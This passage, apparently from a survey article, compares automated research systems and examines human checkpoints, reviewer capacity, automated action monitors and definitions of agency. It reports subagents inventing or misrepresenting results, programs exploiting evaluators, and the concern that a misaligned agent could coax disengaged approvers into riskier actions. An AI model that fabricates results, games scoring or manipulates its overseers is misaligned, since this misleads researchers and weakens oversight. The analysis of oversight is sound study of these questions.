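The single agent needed about half as many cycles as OpenEvolve, with less than a sixth of the evaluations. But OpenEvolve runs an evaluation after one model answer, while a CORAL agent may first reason, write code and run its own tests. On this task it ran such tests in 57 percent of attempts. The runs continued until progress stopped, and the systems did not have equal budgets, so the table doesn't show which one achieved more per dollar.

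Qu and colleagues found that sharing helped the four agents, which did better on this task and two others than the best of four agents working alone. About two-thirds of the sharing agents' new records built on another agent's program. Notes and skills also helped a single agent, which reached only 1,601 cycles without them.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues repeated the task with the newer Claude Opus 5 and gave each system the same amount to spend on the model. Each entry is the lowest cycle count within the budget:

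| System | $25 | $50 | $75 | $100 | $118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 973 | 960 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,119 | 1,098 | 1,098 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,157 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,210 | 1,187 | 1,156 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,178 | 1,174 | 1,174 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any other system did with $118. EvoX came second and beat CORAL at every budget. OpenEvolve was slightly ahead of CORAL at $25 and within one cycle of it at $50. Control by an agent is therefore not enough to win, since CORAL has it and did not consistently beat EvoX or OpenEvolve.

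The choice of model also made a large difference. OpenEvolve's result improved from 2,740 cycles with Opus 4.6 to 1,174 with Opus 5, which is well below what one CORAL agent reached with Opus 4.6. The budgets in the two studies differed, so the model may not account for the whole improvement.

Every figure in the second table comes from a single run. The gap between AgentDiscover and the rest is probably too wide to be luck, but the 50-cycle difference between EvoX and CORAL could easily be chance. The team also designed AgentDiscover, while it ran the rival systems largely on their default settings.

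### Contests and other problems

Agents look stronger on past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese programming site. In these contests no one knows the perfect answer, and entrants compete for the highest score. Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave four systems Opus 5 and equal budgets of $120 to $200 per contest, then ranked the resulting programs among the original human entrants:

| Contest | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
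|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHC006 | 1st | 4th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC012 | 5th | 9th | 1st | 1st |
| AHC015 | 15th | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| AHC025 | 37th | 21st | 2nd | 1st |
| AHC041 | 10th | 31st | 1st | 1st |

Both agent systems outscored both pipelines in all five contests, even where their ranks tied. This is better evidence for agents than the kernel task because the advantage holds for two separately designed systems. However, these are also single runs. The contests are also old enough that the model may have seen winning solutions in training. All four systems would have had that help, but an agent with room to experiment might make more use of it.

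The advantage is narrower on eleven problems in mathematics and computer systems. With Opus 4.6, a CORAL agent matched or beat OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and EvoX on all of them, averaged over four runs. On the 26-circle packing problem, it scored 2.6360 after 11 evaluations, against 2.6320 for EvoX after 48. AgentDiscover then equalled or slightly improved on CORAL's results. Farahbakhsh and colleagues took the rival scores from the earlier study, except on one problem where they corrected the evaluator. The earlier study doesn't report what each run cost, so the margins are weak evidence of value for money.

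A weaker model can make poor use of this freedom. When Qu and colleagues ran CORAL with the open model MiniMax M2.5, a single agent averaged 2.353 on the circle-packing problem, less than the 2.5 that a plain five-by-five grid gets. Four agents averaged 2.539, about what the grid gets with an extra circle in one of its gaps. No pipeline ran with the same model, so it isn't clear whether the model would have done better under fixed rules.

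### No fixed search rule wins everywhere

A fair comparison of searches that depend on chance needs many runs. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (July 2026), Gupta, Lei and colleagues compared 30 fixed harnesses using more than 3.1 million rollouts. A rollout is one model answer, which the evaluator then scores.

Their baseline takes the best program so far, asks the model for several new versions, scores them and repeats. They then added features one at a time until they had rebuilt OpenEvolve. The first additions changed how the harness picks a parent:

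$$\text{parent drawn from } \begin{cases} \text{the } K \text{ best programs}, & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon \\ \text{all earlier programs}, & \text{with probability } \epsilon. \end{cases}$$

This is the baseline when $K = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$. Later steps used more rounds with fewer new versions in each, put extra programs in the prompt, and added MAP-Elites and islands.

A second series of additions led to the search rule of TTT-Discover, a system that also trains its model on the problem during the search. Gupta and colleagues tested only the search rule. It treats programs as a family tree, and an early version picks the program $x$ with the highest value of

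$$Q(x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log(N_p + 1)}{1 + N_x}}.$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the best score among $x$ and all its descendants, $N_x$ is the number of times the search has already built on $x$, and $N_p$ is the same count for its parent. The constant $c$ scales the bonus given to programs the search has rarely built on. A program with successful descendants ranks high, but its bonus shrinks each time the search builds on it.

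Pairing four open models with three mathematical problems, including circle packing, gave 12 pairs. The models had between 3 billion and 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Within each pair, every harness had the same number of rollouts per run, from 160 for the largest model to 1,600 for the two smallest. Each harness had five runs per pair, while the baseline had 30 or 100, enough to show how much scores vary by luck.

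Gupta and colleagues then measured how often the best of a harness's five runs beat the best of five randomly drawn baseline runs on at least seven of the 12 pairs. The leading harness, which used the best program 80 percent of the time and otherwise drew from the whole history, won in 91 percent of the draws. But among 30 harnesses, one is likely to do well by chance, and after a correction for the number of tests, the result was far from significant (p = 0.678). The full OpenEvolve recipe came last, winning in 3 percent of the draws.

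No harness was reliably better than the baseline, and the best choice changed with the model and the problem. The result also weakens the evidence for agents that comes from beating OpenEvolve, a complicated method that often loses to a simple one, at least with these models. All four models are much weaker than Opus 5, so the ranking may not hold for the models in the kernel experiments.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite the study as a reason to let an agent choose the strategy. Gupta and colleagues got an improvement from ordinary code. Their allocator starts 12 runs with different harnesses and stops the weaker ones as scores come in. It keeps five after a quarter of a run, two after half and one after three-quarters. The cost is

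$$\tfrac{1}{4}(12 + 5 + 2 + 1) = 5 \text{ full runs}.$$

This works because early scores carry information. By the halfway point, the correlation between a run's current and final rank was above 0.7 on 11 of the 12 pairs. With the same budget of five full runs, the average scores were:

| How the budget is spent | Average score (percent) |
|---|---|
| One random harness, five times | 82.49 |
| The baseline, five times | 84.35 |
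| Five different harnesses, once each | 84.54 |
| The allocator | 85.75 |

The gain is modest. Almost two-thirds of the net improvement over the baseline comes from one pairing of model and problem, the smallest model on a problem about arranging points to form large triangles. Gupta and colleagues also didn't run the allocator live, but simulated its decisions by repeatedly sampling recorded runs. Still, code that only compares scores did better than committing to one harness in advance, and none of the harnesses in the study included a coding agent.

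### Agency, adaptation or more computation

Unlike OpenEvolve, AgentDiscover has an agent that chooses what to read, changes strategy during the run and tests programs before submitting them. It also spends more computation on each candidate. Any of these differences could have raised the scores.

Vesper helps separate the effect of an agent controlling the search from the effect of more work on each candidate, because a fixed rule still picks the parents. Ishibashi and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve on packing 26 circles, with the same model and 40 million tokens for each. Vesper spent about 90,000 tokens on each candidate and reached 2.63599. OpenEvolve spent about 26,500 and reached 2.54142, although it tried more than three times as many candidates. Vesper achieved this gain without an agent controlling the search, through more work on each candidate and probably through the chance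 to find and repair mistakes.

There were only two runs per condition, and OpenEvolve did unusually badly. By contrast, it reached 2.6293 in 100 rounds with Opus 4.6 in the study by Qu and colleagues. The agents' tokens also cost more, so Ishibashi and colleagues raised OpenEvolve's budget to the roughly $390 spent on Vesper, and it still reached only 2.502. Judging by the price per token, though, this run used GPT-5.2, while Vesper used the version of that model specialised for code.

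In Vesper, letting agents query the trial database did not clearly help. With the check for cheating on, agents scored 2.63110 with database access and 2.63599 without it. The pattern was the same with a cheaper model. Reading the database uses tokens that could have been used to generate more candidates. Qu and colleagues concede that they couldn't determine whether their agents' way of inspecting past attempts works better than retrieval by a fixed rule.

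EvE provides some evidence that adaptation helps. Yu and Yang applied it to a model that predicts how physical systems change over time. They compared agents that kept revising their guidance with agents whose guidance stayed fixed, with only two runs of each version. Both runs with continuing revision ended at almost the same low error, while the fixed versions were less consistent. Even the best-rated guidance from an earlier run did poorly when they froze it and started a new search with it, perhaps because it suited the late stages of a search and not the beginning.

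Agents control the search in both AgentDiscover and CORAL, so something else must explain AgentDiscover's advantage. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit memory with less overhead and fresh sessions. Across their experiments, when a search had gone more than five candidates without progress, improvement was more likely after a new session. The restarts were not random, so the stalls that led to a restart may have differed from those that didn't.

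They tested the meta agent more carefully by running one scheduling problem five times and copying each run at three points, which gave 15 pairs of an original and a copy. In each pair, the meta agent guided only the copy's next search agent. With guidance, the search agent beat the previous best within two candidates in 73 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent without it. The guided copy finished ahead in ten cases, tied in two and finished behind in three. But the meta agent used a stronger model than the search agent, so some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model.

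The same team found no clear saving from running agents in parallel. Four agents sharing a database found good solutions sooner than one agent, but at equal cost the results were about the same. This is compatible with CORAL's finding that four sharing agents beat four isolated ones, because sharing can improve a group's results without making the group more cost-effective than one agent that works for longer.

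A direct test would give the same coding agent the same budget and vary only whether the agent or a fixed rule picks the parent. None of these studies ran that test. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have not analysed which strategies their agents follow, so it is unclear whether the agents are inventing new ways to search or reproducing MAP-Elites from textbook descriptions in their training data.

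## Which decisions do humans still make, and what happens when they stop?

The agents in CORAL and AgentDiscover run the search, but people still choose the problem, write the evaluator and decide what to do with the result. Other systems have taken over some of these decisions.

### From a question to a finished paper

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, generates ideas for machine learning research, programs and runs the experiments, and writes full papers on the results. The original version starts from a code template, a small working experiment that people have prepared for a research area. The template limits what the system can study, much as the seed program does in AlphaEvolve.

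AI Scientist-v2 works without templates. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's developers entered three of its papers for a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The reviewers did not know who had written the papers. One paper scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the developers then withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

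This is weak evidence that the system does good research. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and 2021, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Kirgis and colleagues add that papers are now cheap to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the successes. People also helped with another well-known case, a paper that the company Intology produced with its system Zochi for the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the reviewers.

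Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a laboratory robot originally designed for drug discovery. They gave the system information on the genome and metabolism of brewer's yeast, along with earlier studies. According to the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the system picks biological questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the outcomes and uses them to refine its model of the yeast.

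The system chooses questions only within a field that people marked out. Ross King, the senior author, says that scientists remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics. These systems divide the decisions as follows:

| Decision | AlphaEvolve and CORAL | AI Scientist-v2 | Chalmers laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | People | The system, within machine learning | The system, within yeast biology |
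| Design the test | People write the evaluator | The system | The system |
| Judge the outcome | The evaluator program | The system, in the paper it writes | The system |
| Decide what the result is worth | People | Workshop reviewers | People |

### Five roles for the user

The table shows who makes a decision, but not how closely a person is involved when the system makes it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe that involvement with five roles. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user. In the circle-packing problem, the roles might look like this:

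| Level | Role of the user | What the user does | On circle packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | A mathematician decides on each change and has the agent write the code |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The mathematician works on the corners while the agent tries different ways to adjust the radii |
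| 3 | Consultant | Answers questions and gives feedback while the agent leads | The agent asks which of two arrangements looks more promising |
| 4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck, and signs off on important actions | The agent asks before it submits a record to Packomania |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | The agent packs the circles and submits the record without asking |

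Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of how capable it is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The level can also change while the tools stay the same. In their main example, one agent with a browser and a code editor handles the same request, a report on the economic effects of AI, at all five levels.

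Giving a level of autonomy for each decision is more informative than giving one for a whole research project. For example, a CORAL user does an operator's work before the run, writing the task and the evaluator, but is close to an observer once the run starts.

Some disagreements about autonomy arise from the use of different scales. Feng and colleagues give The AI Scientist as an example of an observer-level agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of definitions, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. One scale it lists reserves the top level for a system that can perform all tasks without oversight, whereas an observer-level agent only has to perform its own task. Companies have begun to use the five roles to sort their agents by risk. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts them and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

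### What AI companies report about their own research

Companies that develop AI also use it to do their research. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published figures on how much of this work their models now do.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from AL0 to AL5 that Epoch AI, a research organisation, developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main levels:

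- At AL0, AI is not involved.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates". It can do large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI finds a problem, works out what to do, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it with no person involved.

In August 2026, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

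According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic calculated the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and grouping them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation, so Anthropic's models were assessing their own share of the work.

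AL4 could also cover very different kinds of supervision. In one task, the supervisor might have to approve the plan before the agent starts, while in another, the supervisor might be free to look at the work at any time and never do so. Both tasks could count towards the 26 percent, although only the first has a human checkpoint.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour.

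OpenAI looked at agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, much less than the few days in its definition. In more than half of the tasks that succeeded, a person had stepped in at least once. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the analysis left out those with an uncertain outcome. The figure doesn't distinguish short clarifications from corrections that saved the task, so it is hard to tell how many tasks would have failed without a person.

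The agents also did little of the high-level planning. Such planning made up a minimal fraction of the text they produced, even though their use rose in every category of research work between January and August. According to the company, people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

OpenAI used the power to pause that summer, but restricting one model did not reduce the total amount of work much. On 7 August the company restricted research with Astra, its most capable model, because of early evidence that it might be dangerous in cyberattacks. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85 percent of the drop.

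All these figures are self-reported. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way the questions were framed. The September index uses work records instead of a survey, which answers some of this criticism, but outsiders cannot check the records.

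### How much can people review?

Approving results takes time, and the amount depends on where the checkpoint is. CORAL's four agents submitted 596 candidates on the kernel task. Suppose that 54 of them set a new best score, and that a person needs five minutes to review one program:

| What the person reviews | Number | Time | What the person could miss even with perfect judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
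| Every candidate, before it runs | 596 | About 50 hours | Actions the agents take outside the submitted programs |
| Every new best score | 54 | 4.5 hours | A low-scoring program that did damage while it ran |
| The final program | 1 | 5 minutes | Any damage during the run |

Reviewing everything would take one person more than six working days, and the agents would spend much of that time waiting. The middle option works well for finding evaluator exploitation, because a program that cheats successfully usually scores high, but it works poorly for finding programs that contact an outside server, because those can score zero.

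Larger runs make a full review harder. Klarna tested nearly 6,000 candidates with AlphaEvolve in three weeks. At five minutes each, reviewing them all would have taken about 500 hours, or roughly four people working full time over the same three weeks.

Anthropic faces the same problem on a larger scale. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August, and an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. A second monitor looks at finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. About 50 of these reach a person. At five minutes each, reviewing those 50 would take about four hours a week, while reviewing all 100,000 would require more than 200 full-time reviewers.

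The amount of code is also growing faster than the time people have to read it. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the daily volume per engineer over the preceding three months was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Rai in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. An engineer who read code for an hour a day in 2024 would need more than 45 hours a day to read the same share of it as carefully. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had already become the bottleneck by the middle of the year.

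When people are the slowest part of the process, there is pressure to remove them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes a study of work inside Anthropic in which agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person's instructions, feedback or approval. Removing every wait would let an agent do up to five times as much in the same time. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. In NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, an engineer from the same study describes facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention."

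### When does a checkpoint work?

A system can wait for a person's approval at every step and still be badly supervised, because the person may approve everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and see it as a risk particularly for approvers, who have little to do between requests and can lose track of the work. The researchers also worry that an agent whose goals conflict with the user's could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve riskier actions.

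A checkpoint catches a flawed result only if the result reaches the reviewer and the reviewer recognises the flaw. If $q$ is the share of flawed results that reach the reviewer and $d$ is the chance that the reviewer spots the flaw and rejects the result, then

$$\text{share of flawed results caught} = q \times d.$$

A reviewer who glances at every result and notices one flaw in five catches 20 percent of flawed results. Studying a random tenth of the results and noticing nine flaws in ten catches only 9 percent. Careful review of a few results works better when something directs the reviewer to the suspicious ones, which is the purpose of Anthropic's second monitor. The published numbers include neither the share of results reviewed nor the share of flaws noticed. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor often misses it. One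 way to find out would be to plant known errors and count how many get through.

Users can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still watch it closely. *Anthropic Measures AI Agent Autonomy in Real-World Use* (ypyl, 2026) summarises Anthropic's early 2026 analysis of millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code. It reports that experienced users gave the agent more autonomy but also monitored it actively, and that the agent often stopped on its own to ask for clarification. A user who watches and interrupts may catch more mistakes than one who clicks "approve" fifty times, but because the agent doesn't wait for approval, a mistake can go through during a moment of inattention.

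Anthropic has since moved most of these approvals from users to a classifier, a program that judges whether an action is safe. The Daily AI Digest's *D.A.D. Week In Review* (2026) reports that Claude Code was to use the classifier by default from 14 August 2026. The system still has to wait for approval, and whether the change makes it less safe depends on how carefully users were reading the requests.

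### What expert reviewers caught

The best evidence on what human acceptance adds comes from an experiment in which agents made nearly every other decision. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

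The first question was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them. The second asked for a way to detect when the data given to a tabular model has shifted from its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional money for GPUs. People chose the questions and budgets, and the agents chose the methods, designed and ran the experiments, and wrote the papers.

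The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the harness, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

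The original authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. On the second question, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a huge leap". The first agent had planned about 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' first attempts, and dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data.

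The agents had received warnings about many of these problems. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. But it listed the serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They did not start again, although they had time and more than half their model budget left.

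If an automated reviewer had decided whether to accept the papers, the outcome would have depended heavily on which reviewer was used. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts, so a system that relied on it alone could have passed work that the experts considered clearly unfit to publish. The agents' own reviewer would have stopped both papers, but that doesn't show that it can recognise good research, because both papers were bad and it might reject everything.

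Kirgis and colleagues also say that expert grading of this depth takes days, which is why they studied only two papers. Five minutes may be enough to check a short program that an evaluator has already tested, but not to judge a research paper.

Even a careful reader of the paper will miss some problems. In one run, the agent saved an access token, a kind of password, in the project's code repository, and the team found it by reading the logs. They also found five cases in which subagents, helpers started by the main agent, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check their work and caught all five before the final draft.

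The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But the team released the reviews for others to check, and a repeat of the second task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in similar ways. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing. The team plans to test stronger models, including Opus 5.

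The experiment doesn't show which human checkpoint matters most, because it left out nearly all of them at once. Feng and colleagues propose a test that changes the user's involvement step by step. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a target $T$, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. If $A(\ell)$ is the share of tasks the agent completes at level $\ell$, its level of autonomy is

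$$\ell^{*} = \max\{\ell : A(\ell) \ge T\}.$$

For example, if the target is to complete 80 percent of tasks, an agent that completes 55 percent alone, 70 percent with approvals and 84 percent with advice would be at level 3, where the user is a consultant.

This would measure how much help an agent needs to succeed. To measure what each checkpoint catches, researchers could run the same system with all its checkpoints, then remove one at a time and count the extra errors in the final results. Neither team ran this test, which could show, for instance, whether a short conversation at hour five, when the first agent stopped exploring, would have helped more than days of expert review at the end.

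## At what point does the system become an agent?

Georgiev and colleagues call AlphaEvolve an agent, although fixed code chooses every program that its language model works on. The programmer Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. Under some definitions, a research system becomes an agent as soon as its loop closes, but under others it becomes one only when a model takes over the search.

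### Control over the next step

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, the guide Willison was praising, does define the word. Written by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang in December 2024, it distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, language models and tools follow code paths that programmers wrote in advance, while in an agent the model directs its own process and decides how to use its tools.

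One workflow in the guide is a loop in which one model call writes an answer, such as a translation, and another criticises it. AlphaEvolve has much the same structure, except that a program evaluates the answers, so it is a workflow however long it runs unattended. AgentDiscover is an agent because its model controls the search.

The line is harder to draw when a model makes only some of the decisions. In Vesper, a coding agent works inside a workflow with a fixed search rule. Schluntz and Zhang describe a system in which a central model decides at run time how to split a task and hands the parts to other models. They list it as a workflow, presumably because code still fixes the sequence of splitting, delegating and combining.

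### Adaptation to a different score

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. The paper contrasts agents with things that produce a result by accident, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

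They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The mouse's chances of finding it are

$$\text{going right: } pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.70, \qquad \text{going left: } (1-p)q + p(1-q) = 0.30.$$

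If an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that is aware of the change goes left.

The mouse must also respond to the cheese's location because its choice affects where it ends up. If the choice had no such effect, the mouse would have no reason to respond. Kenton and colleagues test this by cutting the link between the choice and its effects and checking that the response disappears.

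The mouse can learn about the change from repeated trials without being told, as long as the new probability applies in every trial and the experimenter measures the mouse's behaviour after the learning has settled. Changing the probability in a single trial is not a valid test, because the mouse has no chance to adapt. This matters for automated research, where a system may learn about a change only through its scores.

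Suppose that someone secretly changes the evaluator for packing 26 circles. Instead of the sum of the radii, it now returns the radius of the smallest circle, so making one circle bigger than the rest no longer earns anything. Two simple arrangements change places:

| Arrangement | Old score: sum of radii | New score: smallest radius |
|---|---|---|
| Five-by-five grid with a small circle in one gap | 2.541 | 0.041 |
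| 26 equal circles on a six-by-six grid | 2.167 | 0.083 |

The written task still says to maximise the sum.

If the score changes but the prompt doesn't, a single model call doesn't adapt, and the model is just as likely as before to write a program for the old score. If the prompt described the new score, the model would probably write a different program. Kenton and colleagues allow an experimenter to tell a person in words about a change, but they don't count a trained policy with fixed parameters as an agent, because it can't adapt after training. A prompted language model falls between these cases, since its parameters are fixed but it can read a description of the change. A further test would be to tell the model that nobody will score its program. If it still tailored the program to the new score, it would be following the wording of the task rather than pursuing the score.

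AlphaEvolve adapts over many rounds. At first its model continues to write programs that maximise the sum of the radii, but the search rule keeps those whose smallest circle happens to be larger, and later proposals build on them. After enough rounds, the best programs should produce circles of nearly equal size. If the evaluator ignored the submitted programs and always scored the same standard packing, the search rule could not favour any program. AlphaEvolve would then not respond to the new score, apart from any effect of the different numbers in the prompt. AlphaEvolve as a whole therefore seems to pass the test.

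AgentDiscover could adapt much faster. An agent that predicted a score of 2.541 and received 0.041 would have a strong clue after one submission that something had changed, and it could run experiments to find out what. It could also decide that the evaluator was broken and continue with the task as written, which would show that it pursues the task description rather than the score.

### Can fixed parts form an agent?

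No single part of AlphaEvolve adapts in this example. The language model keeps its parameters, the search rule stays the same, and the evaluator differs only because a person changed it. Only the contents of the database change in response to the new scores.

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study when several parts amount to one agent. On their account, a group is an agent if treating it as one correctly predicts what it does, including after someone interferes with its parts. Their example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest, while the critic tries to predict the reward for each action accurately. Neither part tries to maximise the reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a system that makes a single decision, the pair behaves like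 one agent trying to maximise it.

Another of their results seems to count against AlphaEvolve being an agent. Suppose that each part behind a decision follows the same rule whatever happens to the rest of the system, and that a simpler description of the whole system stays accurate when someone interferes with the parts and keeps different inputs to the decision distinct. Then the whole system can't be a "non-trivial" agent, meaning one whose way of deciding changes in response to at least some changes around it.

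Whether this result applies to AlphaEvolve depends on how one describes the database. If its contents are an input, the search rule and the language model always treat the same input the same way, and the result counts against agency. If the contents are part of how AlphaEvolve currently decides, then how it decides changes as scores come in. The result then doesn't apply, and AlphaEvolve as a whole can pass the adaptation test although none of its parts does.

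Kenton and colleagues take the second approach with a program that repeatedly chooses among slot machines. When they treat its policy for the next choice as changed by earlier payouts, their method identifies the program as an agent. AlphaEvolve learns from earlier scores in a similar way.

AgentDiscover's language model also has fixed parameters during a run, and everything the system learns is in its context or its database. If having fixed parts means that AlphaEvolve does not adapt, then AgentDiscover does not adapt either.

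A group can also resemble a single agent to varying degrees. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens who vote on pollution levels. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as one agent. Compared with assuming that nothing would change, this reduced the prediction error by 95 percent under one voting system and by 89 percent when the median vote decided, but increased it by 9 percent when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AlphaEvolve by changing the score and measuring how well the single goal of raising it predicts the new programs.

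### Agent or device

People usually explain a falling stone by physics and an animal's behaviour by what it wants. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls these the physical and the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between them into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. If both kinds of explanation start out equally likely, the probability that a system is an agent is

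$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is the same for a device, averaged over possible rules. In one version, a goal or rule that takes $\ell$ bits to write down gets a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so short explanations count for more. If a 20-bit goal and a 25-bit rule predict the behaviour equally well, and there are no other explanations, the probability that the system is an agent is 32/33, or about 97 percent.

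A thermostat falls near the middle because its rule, "start heating when the room is too cold", is about as simple as the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature". AlphaGo, a Go-playing system, contains a network that can play well by only reacting to the board, without looking ahead. A list of the network's parameters would be enormous, but the goal of winning at Go is easy to state. Orseau and colleagues conclude that even a purely reactive system can be naturally described in terms of goals.

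They tested the calculation on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. If the triangle is an agent, it might be heading for any of the balloons. If it is a device, it might follow any of $4^{24}$ rules, about 280 trillion, that choose the next move from the last move and whatever is directly ahead. A goal explained some paths better, and a rule explained others better.

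AlphaEvolve could count as an agent for some parts of its behaviour but not others. The search rule is the best guide to which program it will build on next, which favours the device explanation. Knowing that its best programs will score highly is more useful for predicting what they will look like after thousands of rounds. In AgentDiscover, assuming a goal should help with both predictions, because no fixed rule selects the next program.

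Kenton and colleagues object that this method considers only what a system actually does. It might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent because the rock does its job perfectly. Similarly, someone who saw only the record packings from Sander's system could credit the loop with what its starting program had already achieved. Changing the score would show what the loop does. Kenton and colleagues also note that the method reveals little when a system has few possible behaviours, because even an arbitrary rule is then very short.

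### Selection and control

Many automated research systems search for a good answer, which can be very different from acting in the world. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) distinguishes the two. In selection, a process tries many options, gets feedback on each and then outputs one. Trying an option doesn't make the others better or worse, and only the final choice matters. In control, a system such as a heat-seeking missile gets only one path through the world, and each action affects the outcome and the options that remain.

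Circle packing is mostly selection, because a bad candidate wastes only some money and the system can discard it and return to any earlier program. A simple search can try almost everything when each test takes little computing, but choosing the next candidate well becomes important when a test takes a lot, as when AlphaEvolve uses 100 hours of computing on one candidate. Demski regards this choice as a form of control, because the search can't recover the computing it used on a poor test.

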